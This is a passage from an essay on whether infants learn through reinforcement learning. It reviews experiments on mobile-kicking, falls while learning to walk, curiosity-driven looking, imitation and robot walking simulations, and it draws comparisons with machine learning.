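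These figures are the opinions of six researchers, and nobody defined "10% of behaviour". It could mean a tenth of an animal's actions, a tenth of what it learns or a tenth of the differences between animals. Lowet's argument from brain size is also weak, since a small structure could train much of the rest of the brain. Their argument that reward explains little about how an animal chooses its goals is more persuasive.

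Most experiments can't test how an animal decides what to do with its time. Sennesh complained that when researchers train a monkey to look left or right for a reward, they remove that decision, then dismiss anything else the monkey does as misbehaviour. The same applies to a thirsty mouse that can't move its head and has a spout of sugar water in front of its mouth. Lowet agreed that this was a problem, but said nobody had yet designed an animal experiment that could answer Sennesh's questions.

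## How babies learn, and what the comparison can show

A baby at home chooses what to do, unlike a laboratory monkey that has to look left or right for juice. People who disagree about reinforcement learning therefore often cite babies, but they draw opposite conclusions.

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that children begin by imitating other people. "No, of course not," Sutton replied. He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. He also said that psychologists know of basic learning processes for prediction and trial and error, but none for imitation. He took this as a reason to build agents that have a goal and learn from experience, instead of starting with language models that copy people.

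Critics of reward point out that nobody scores a baby's attempts to reach or crawl, and conclude that learning needs no reward function. A third view is that infants learn a great deal before they can do much. In 2024 Rhodri Cusack and colleagues compared infants to *foundation models*, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data before anyone adapts them to particular tasks. These groups agree about much of what babies do but disagree about its causes, which are far harder to observe.

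### A mobile tied to one foot

In 1969 the psychologists Carolyn and David Rovee ran a ribbon from each infant's ankle to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking made the mobile move. The infants began to kick more. The usual explanation is that the moving mobile is a reward that reinforces the kicks that produce it.

However, a moving toy might simply excite a baby. In 1972 John Watson gave some two-month-olds a mobile that turned when they moved their heads, and others a mobile that moved regardless of what they did. *Detecting contingencies* (Butko and Movellan, 2010) reports evidence that, after four daily ten-minute sessions, the first group had learned to control the mobile. These infants also smiled and cooed at it.

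Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, repeated the ribbon experiment with 16 infants aged three to four months, tracking their feet with infrared cameras. At first the mobile hung still. Then an experimenter made it turn, regardless of how the infant moved. Next, ribbons connected one foot to a sensor, and bigger kicks made the mobile turn faster. Finally, the experimenters removed the ribbons and the mobile stopped.

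| Period | Foot movement, in metres per minute |
|---|---|
| Experimenter turns the mobile | 6.07 |
| First minute with the ribbons | 6.42 |
| Each infant's most active minute with the ribbons | 10.12 |
| After removal of the ribbons | 10.30 |

Sloan and colleagues thought two of these results challenged the usual explanation. Foot movement fell by 34% when the experimenter turned the mobile, although the infants were getting the supposed reward. Foot movement also stayed high after the ribbons came off, when kicking no longer had any effect on the mobile.

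Neither result rules out a reward. A reward teaches an agent to repeat an action only if the reward depends on the action, and the experimenter made sure that it didn't, so babies who stop kicking to watch a toy may still like the toy very much. A reinforcement learner would also keep kicking for a while after the ribbons came off, because its estimate of a kick's value takes time to fall. If the estimate starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.05, it is still about 0.6 after ten unrewarded kicks.

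The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the 34% fall applies to the group's average, the infants moved about 9.2 metres per minute before the mobile had turned, so their most active minute was only about 10% above that. That minute was also chosen from up to six, and the most active of several minutes will usually be above average even if an infant has learned nothing.

With the ribbons attached, infants typically moved for about three seconds and then paused for about two. Sloan and colleagues pointed out that the pauses matter, because an infant who never stopped kicking couldn't tell whether the mobile was turning by itself. Some infants became more active suddenly and early, while others did so gradually. One boy's foot movement nearly doubled after about 95 seconds, which Sloan and colleagues interpreted as the moment he discovered he was in control.

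They described such a change as a phase transition in a system made up of the baby, its brain and its surroundings. This usefully describes *how* the behaviour changed, but a reinforcement learner can also switch abruptly when its estimate for one action overtakes its estimate for another. Fujihira and Taga (2023) also used a dynamical model in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, but noted that the mechanisms by which infants control their actions remain unclear.

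### Seventeen falls an hour

Learning to walk takes much more practice, most of it without an experimenter's toy. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), the psychologist Karen Adolph and colleagues recorded infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour, or about one fall every 140 steps.

New walkers covered more ground than expert crawlers, and did so faster, without falling more often. Adolph and colleagues suggested that this advantage motivates expert crawlers to take up walking, even though it makes them beginners again. Their explanation is based on benefits and drawbacks, so it fits reward maximisation quite well, although it doesn't establish that infants compute a reward.

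Falls are a better test, because a reinforcement learner should avoid whatever leads to a penalty. In 2021 Danyang Han and Adolph examined videos of 563 falls by 138 infants. The infants fussed after 4% of the falls and were usually playing again within seconds. They kept moving as much as before and did not avoid the objects or raised surfaces involved in their falls. A fall therefore doesn't seem to act as a punishment for walking.

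Infants can learn to avoid a fall. In *Learning From Falling* (2006), children aged 15 to 39 months walked into a foam pit marked by distinctive colours or patterns. Some children in every age group needed several falls before they learned to avoid it, and older children were more likely to learn after one. The pit was the obvious cause of these falls, whereas an infant who trips during play may have just put a foot in the wrong place. In that case, even a learner that disliked falling would be wrong to avoid that part of the room.

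Much of this walking also has no obvious destination. In 2019 Justine Hoch and colleagues found that 15-month-olds walked as much in a room without toys as in a room full of them. Adolph presented the current view to machine learning researchers in her talk *Learning while developing* at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Her abstract describes infants' practice as mostly spontaneous and self-motivated, full of errors, and often not directed at a goal.

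This counts against the idea that infants learn to walk because they want to reach particular toys. Something may still evaluate their walking, because a robot with an intrinsic reward for new sights or for control over its movements would also wander around an empty room.

### A robot on infants' paths

Observing infants can't establish whether ignoring falls helps them learn, because the same baby can't learn to walk twice under different penalties for falling. In *Walking and falling*, Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore used a simulated robot loosely modelled on Nao, a humanoid robot 57 centimetres tall.

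They recorded the paths of 75 infants aged 15 months during 20 minutes of play and sorted the infants into five groups of 15. For each group, they joined four minutes of walking per infant into a one-hour training path, including turns and stops. The robot could already walk very slowly. As it followed the path from point to point, it used positive and negative rewards to adjust more than 40 settings, such as step length and how high it lifted its feet.

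Ossmy and colleagues tried five penalties for falling, from zero to 100 times the standard one. They then tested each robot on its training path or on one of the other four, with 100 runs for each combination and 12,500 in total. The lower the penalty, the further and better the robots walked, and a penalty of zero worked best. The advantage was larger on unfamiliar paths.

Penalising falls could keep a robot from learning a better gait. Suppose a cautious gait covers 10 metres without a fall, while a bolder one covers 14 metres with two falls. If the reward is 1 per metre with no penalty for falls, the bolder gait scores 14 and the cautious one 10. If each fall subtracts 3, the bolder gait scores only 8, so the robot returns to the cautious gait and never practises the one that could have become better. The simulated arm that learned not to touch a box had a similar problem.

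In an earlier study, from 2018, Ossmy and colleagues trained similar robots on either infants' varied paths or straight lines, circles or squares. The robots trained on infants' paths walked better. In both studies, a feature of infants' behaviour suggested a way to train a machine, and the researchers tested the idea by changing that feature.

The results support training with few punishments, but not training without rewards, since the robots still received rewards as they walked to their targets. Falls probably also slowed them down even when the penalty was zero. The robots always had a next point to reach, whereas the infants often had no destination. Simulated robots can't break but real ones can, so an engineer with a real robot might reasonably accept worse walking in exchange for fewer repairs.

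### Choosing what to look at

Infants can direct their eyes long before they can walk. *Learning in Infancy Is Active, Endogenously Motivated* (Raz and Saxe, 2020) reviews evidence that infants use this ability to choose what they learn about. From birth, they look at some things longer than others. They lose interest in a picture when they see it repeatedly, and lose interest faster if the picture is simple.

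Novelty alone doesn't explain this. Renée Baillargeon and colleagues showed infants a screen that swung through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, and then placed a box in its way. The infants had already seen the full swing, but it now surprised them. They looked longer when the screen still seemed to swing all the way than when it stopped at the box, which they hadn't seen before.

Surprise also affects what infants learn next. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds an object that seemed to pass through a solid wall, then taught them what sound the object made. The infants learned the sound, but not when the object had stopped at the wall as expected. When given the object to play with, they tended to bang it on a table, or to drop it if it had seemed to float. In a later study, infants lost their extra interest in the object once they saw that the wall had a hole in it.

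In 2020 Francesco Poli and colleagues showed eight-month-olds sequences that varied in predictability, and found that the infants were more likely to keep looking while they could still learn from a sequence. Raz and Saxe concluded that infants' looking makes sense only as motivated behaviour. That seems right if "motivated" means that some sights attract an infant more than others because of what the infant already knows. This is weaker than the claim that a separate reward signal trains infants where to look.

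Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity‐based learning in infants*, showed how the difference could matter. They noted that many curious machines have a separate reward module whose size and timing the modeller sets in advance. Their own model instead gets its curiosity from the rule by which it learns. It is a network that tries to reproduce each picture it sees. If i is a number describing part of the picture and o is the network's version of that number, the network changes its connections in proportion to

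(i − o) · o(1 − o).

The first factor is the error, and the second measures how easily the network can change. Suppose the correct number is 1:

| Network's number | Error | Ease of change | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.147 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The network would learn most from the second picture, which it has partly learned already. This resembles the finding that seven- and eight-month-olds attend most to sequences that are neither very predictable nor very surprising. When Twomey and Westermann let the network choose the picture with the largest product each time, it learned more than with any of three other ways of choosing.

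The model needs no separately designed reward module, but it still gives each picture a number and picks the one with the highest, so it keeps scalar evaluation and maximisation. The looking times don't establish whether babies use anything like this rule, because a brain that calculates information gain directly could produce the same times.

### Is infancy a pretraining phase?

If infants can learn by looking, they may do most of their early learning without acting. Cusack and colleagues based their comparison of infants with foundation models on brain scans, which suggest that much of a newborn's brain is already fairly mature. They therefore doubted that infants are helpless because their brains aren't ready. They proposed that helplessness gives infants time to build representations from what they sense before connecting those representations to actions. Later skills would then be easier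 to learn, as robot control was for V-JEPA 2 after its training on video.

In *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents* (2025), Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu agreed that infants learn statistical patterns, but disputed that this learning is at first separate from action. They made four objections.

Infants act from the start and learn from the results. Even fetuses learn how their movements affect what they feel. Between two and five months, infants begin to make sounds to get adults to respond. Different kinds of learning also affect each other. By three months, infants' own experience of acting changes what they expect other people to do.

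The third objection was that infants differ greatly in when they begin to sit, crawl or walk. If a long period without action helped them learn, infants who start moving early should be at a disadvantage later. But infants who walk earlier tend to talk earlier. Finally, much of what newborns do is already useful to them. They turn towards a touch on the cheek to find the breast, and their eye contact and smiles attract caregivers.

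The first objection is the strongest against a strict division into stages, because infants who cry to bring a parent are already acting on something they have learned. The correlation between walking and talking is weaker evidence. Some children may develop quickly in several ways at once, so early walkers could still have lost something by walking early that a comparison between children doesn't reveal.

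Cusack's proposal could still hold in a weaker form, in which infants build general representations while they are acting. But the analogy with a foundation model would then be less exact, because the model doesn't choose its training data, whereas what infants see next depends on where they turn their heads. Neither side's argument removes evaluation altogether. Cusack and colleagues propose that infants connect their representations to action later, while Zettersten and colleagues credit infants with goals and rewards from the beginning.

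### Copying other people

Sutton's claim about imitation concerns another way infants might learn without reward. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants between 12 and 21 days old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people are born able to imitate.

Later results were less consistent. In a study published in 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants four times between the ages of one and nine weeks. The infants were no more likely to produce a gesture after seeing it than after seeing a different one. Meltzoff and others reanalysed the data and argued that it did contain evidence that the infants copied tongue protrusion. A 2021 meta-analysis of 26 articles, led by Jacqueline Davis, found an imitation effect on average, but its size depended on which researchers had run the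 study. Newborns may imitate only under conditions that some laboratories create better than others, or the positive results may come from flexible choices in how researchers collected and analysed the data.

This dispute leaves Sutton's claim about the first weeks of life plausible, but his broader claim goes too far, because infants clearly imitate later. Twomey and Westermann describe an experiment in which 16-month-olds copied new actions more often if they had been allowed to choose the toy. Patel also raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which has too many difficult steps for anyone to work out alone, so children have to learn it from their elders. Sutton accepted the example but considered such learning a small addition to trial and error and prediction.

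Sutton was more persuasive about what imitation leaves out. A child who hears the word "ball" can't observe which muscle movements produced it. The child may want to make the same sound, he said, but has no examples of the actions needed. A robot that learns from demonstrations often has such examples, because the recording includes the commands sent to its motors.

Imitation in infants is therefore more like reaching for a goal than copying an answer. The child hears a target sound and has to find movements that produce it. The other person has given the child a way to evaluate its attempts without giving a reward. This is an important alternative to inventing a score, but the child still needs a good deal of trial and error.

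### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Computer simulations can test whether a behaviour requires the mechanism that researchers attribute to it. In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues built a simulated infant, or "babybot", for the mobile experiment. Other researchers had taken increased kicking as evidence that infants have a *sense of agency*, meaning that they understand that they are making the mobile move. The babybot had no representation of cause and effect, yet it also came to move the connected limb more.

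This shows that an increase in kicking isn't enough to establish that infants have a sense of agency, though they may still have one. The babybot failed to reproduce one pattern, a further increase in movement after the limb was disconnected. It is hard to tell whether the infants studied by Sloan and colleagues showed this pattern, because the reported test compared their movement after disconnection with their single most active minute beforehand, not with the whole period.

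Butko and Movellan used simulation for the opposite purpose, to show that a reward *could* explain a behaviour that looks like conversation. In an experiment from the 1980s, ten-month-olds sat in front of a robot. For some infants, the robot made sounds in reply to theirs, while for others it played back the sounds from another infant's session. The first group made five times as many sounds as the second. One boy, known as Baby-9, would make a sound and then wait quietly, as if for an answer.

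Butko and Movellan asked when a baby should make sounds if it only wanted to find out whether anybody was responding. They gave a simulated baby the reward

r = − H(S | history),

where S is whether a responsive agent is present and H is the baby's remaining uncertainty. If it thinks there is a 50% chance, the uncertainty is 1 bit and the reward is −1. If it is 99% sure either way, the reward is about −0.08. The baby earns as much for discovering that nobody is there as for discovering that somebody is.

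A baby can't hear others over its own voice, so a simulated baby that maximised only its next reward would stay silent forever. One that maximised reward over a longer period made a sound, waited long enough for a reply, and then listened to the background noise for comparison. It left an average of 5.92 seconds between sounds, while Baby-9 left 5.83.

The match is striking, but it is with one baby, whose behaviour Butko and Movellan had chosen to explain because it was so remarkable. His gaps ranged from 3.56 to 10.32 seconds. The model's timing also depended on how quickly four people had replied to a robot, so an infant who had only learned to leave people time to answer might behave similarly.

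They then showed that temporal-difference learning could discover the strategy within 60,000 sounds, the number they estimated an infant makes in ten months. This makes reinforcement learning a plausible explanation, but they acknowledged that the strategy might instead have evolved and appear as the brain matures. Baby-9's behaviour at ten months can't show whether the strategy was learned or inherited. Finding out would require following infants as they grew and, ideally, changing how quickly people replied to them.

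### A reward that nobody can observe

Even experiments described as studies of infant reinforcement learning usually have to assume what the reward is. In *All contexts are not created equal*, Werchan and Amso (2021) showed 39 nine-month-olds faces on coloured backgrounds. Each combination of face and colour predicted where on a screen a cartoon would appear, and the researchers measured how quickly the infants looked there. The infants seemed to use the faces to organize what they learned about the colours, which helped them when they saw new faces.

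Werchan and Amso called this reinforcement learning and described the cartoons as rewarding. The cartoons may well have been, but an infant could also get faster by learning a world model that predicts where things appear. The physical evidence is also indirect. Werchan and Amso cited earlier work in which infants' pupils widened and their blinking increased in response to their caregiver, but they described these only as "purported" signs of dopamine activity. Dopamine may also signal more than reward.

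Behaviour alone can't show whether infants learn by maximising reward, since any consistent policy maximises some reward. If an infant crosses an empty room, a modeller with enough freedom to choose can always find a reward that fits, such as one for movement, new views, improved balance or a parent's smile. A critic can't use a video of the infant walking to prove that it has no reward either, because an internal reward wouldn't be visible.

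### What evolution supplies

A newborn's brain already has some structure. Spontaneous movements, which need no outside stimulus, begin about seven and a half weeks into pregnancy, according to Fujihira and Taga. Raz and Saxe proposed that infants are born knowing how to learn rather than what to learn, with motives such as an interest in information and in people.

Infants' bodies also protect them when they fall. Ossmy and colleagues noted that infants are light, slow and close to the ground, so a fall involves 18 times less energy than it would if they had an adult's size and speed. They bend their knees, put out their hands and mostly land on well-padded parts. Infants can therefore ignore falls, but an adult-sized robot that did the same would soon be damaged.

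Natural selection could also have supplied an internal reward, as Singh and colleagues illustrated in a simulation of evolution. If so, selection among its ancestors is the only reason a baby doesn't need a programmer to score its actions. A machine without that history would need another source of evaluation.

This argument has limits because evolution can't have encoded everything an infant later knows in its genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each holding at most 2 bits, so it contains no more than about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify every connection in a brain, and no gene could contain the layout of a particular kitchen. Evolution more plausibly supplied the body, the rough structure of the brain, some reflexes and drives, and the rules by which experience changes the rest.

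Sutton and Patel disagree partly about whether machines need a substitute for this inheritance. In a later essay, Patel argued that imitation complements reinforcement learning, because a model of human behaviour gives a machine a useful starting point for learning about the world. Sutton's squirrel doesn't start by copying text, but its initial connections aren't random.

### The people around the baby

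Caregivers influence what infants learn, even when they aren't deliberately teaching. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes a study that recorded the expressions, voices, gaze and head positions of 132 mothers and their four-month-olds second by second. Each tended to follow changes in the other, so when one smiled, the other became more likely to smile.

A mother's smile is a consequence of her infant's action, and something in the infant must make it welcome. But the smile also carries information about what another person approves of. Infants therefore do learn with feedback from outside, even though nobody gives them a numerical score.

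Adults also select an infant's experience. They put toys within reach, block the stairs and remove sharp objects, so the infant can make thousands of mistakes without making a fatal one. Zettersten and colleagues suggested that humans may stay dependent for so long because it gives them time to learn from others. A robot left alone in an ordinary house would lack this protection and have no one to learn from.

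### Counting an infant's experience

Whether babies learn from much less data than machines depends on what we count. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day has about 3,650 hours of experience by its first birthday. The encoder of V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video, which would take that infant more than 270 years to watch. But the part that learned about robot movements used less than 62 hours, or about six of the infant's days.

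Hours of experience are also a poor unit for comparing infants with networks, because infants feel their limbs, hear their own voices and choose where to look, while a network that watches video does none of these things. At the rates Adolph and colleagues measured, an infant who played actively for six hours would take about 14,000 steps and fall about 100 times. Each step gives the infant information about balance that a video of someone else walking doesn't contain.

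The amount of experience a learner needs can also depend heavily on details of the model. Butko and Movellan's simulated baby needed up to 60,000 sounds to learn to plan ten seconds ahead, and 230,000 to learn to plan 13 seconds ahead. At 200 sounds a day, the longer plan would take over three years to learn. Neither figure measures how efficiently real babies learn, and neither includes whatever evolution had already contributed.

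### A learner that keeps changing

*Motor Development* (2015) emphasises that infants learn while their bodies and surroundings are changing. Longer legs change how an infant needs to balance, and learning to walk brings new objects within reach. Most robots, by contrast, keep the same body throughout training.

A change in skill can even make earlier knowledge useless. In experiments Adolph published in 1997, experienced crawlers had learned to slide safely down steep slopes. When the same infants had just started to walk, she put them at the top of a slope on their hands and knees, the position they knew well. About half the time, they stood up, walked over the edge and fell, and an experimenter had to catch them.

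The infant learner that engineers might copy therefore changes with age. A method that works for a three-month-old with a mobile may not be the one a walking child uses, so it would be a mistake to combine the most impressive abilities from each age into a single imaginary learner. The changes may help infants learn by limiting what they have to deal with at any one time, but researchers would have to compare learners with and without the changes to find out.

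### What a sound inference would need

Babies learn to walk and talk without a programmer writing a reward for each skill, so we know that a physical system can do this. We can't conclude that every physical system can, or tell which parts of a baby a machine would need. Someone who wants to build a machine that learns the way babies do first has to identify the mechanism they use.

Watching infants learn when nobody rewards them would be enough to show that outside reward is unnecessary, but not that nothing in the infant computes a scalar reward. To test that, researchers would need to change the suspected reward while keeping everything else as similar as possible. For example, they could let two groups of infants control mobiles by kicking, with equal control and equally predictable movement, but make one group's mobile much nicer to look at. If both groups kicked equally, the pleasure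 of watching would be a less likely reward, although control itself could still be one.

Researchers should also set out how the explanations' predictions differ before the experiment begins. They could run the same task with a simulated infant that learns from reward, one that seeks information and one like the babybot. The designers would have to account for both the infants who learn and those who don't, without adjusting the models separately for each.

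Researchers would then have to show that the result works in a machine, and report honestly the machine's body, its starting knowledge and the help it received. Ossmy and colleagues tested the penalty for falling this way, because they could change it and keep the rest of the robot the same. To test learning without reward, researchers would also have to remove the robot's rewards for reaching its targets, replace them with the mechanism they think infants use, and see whether the robot still learned to walk.
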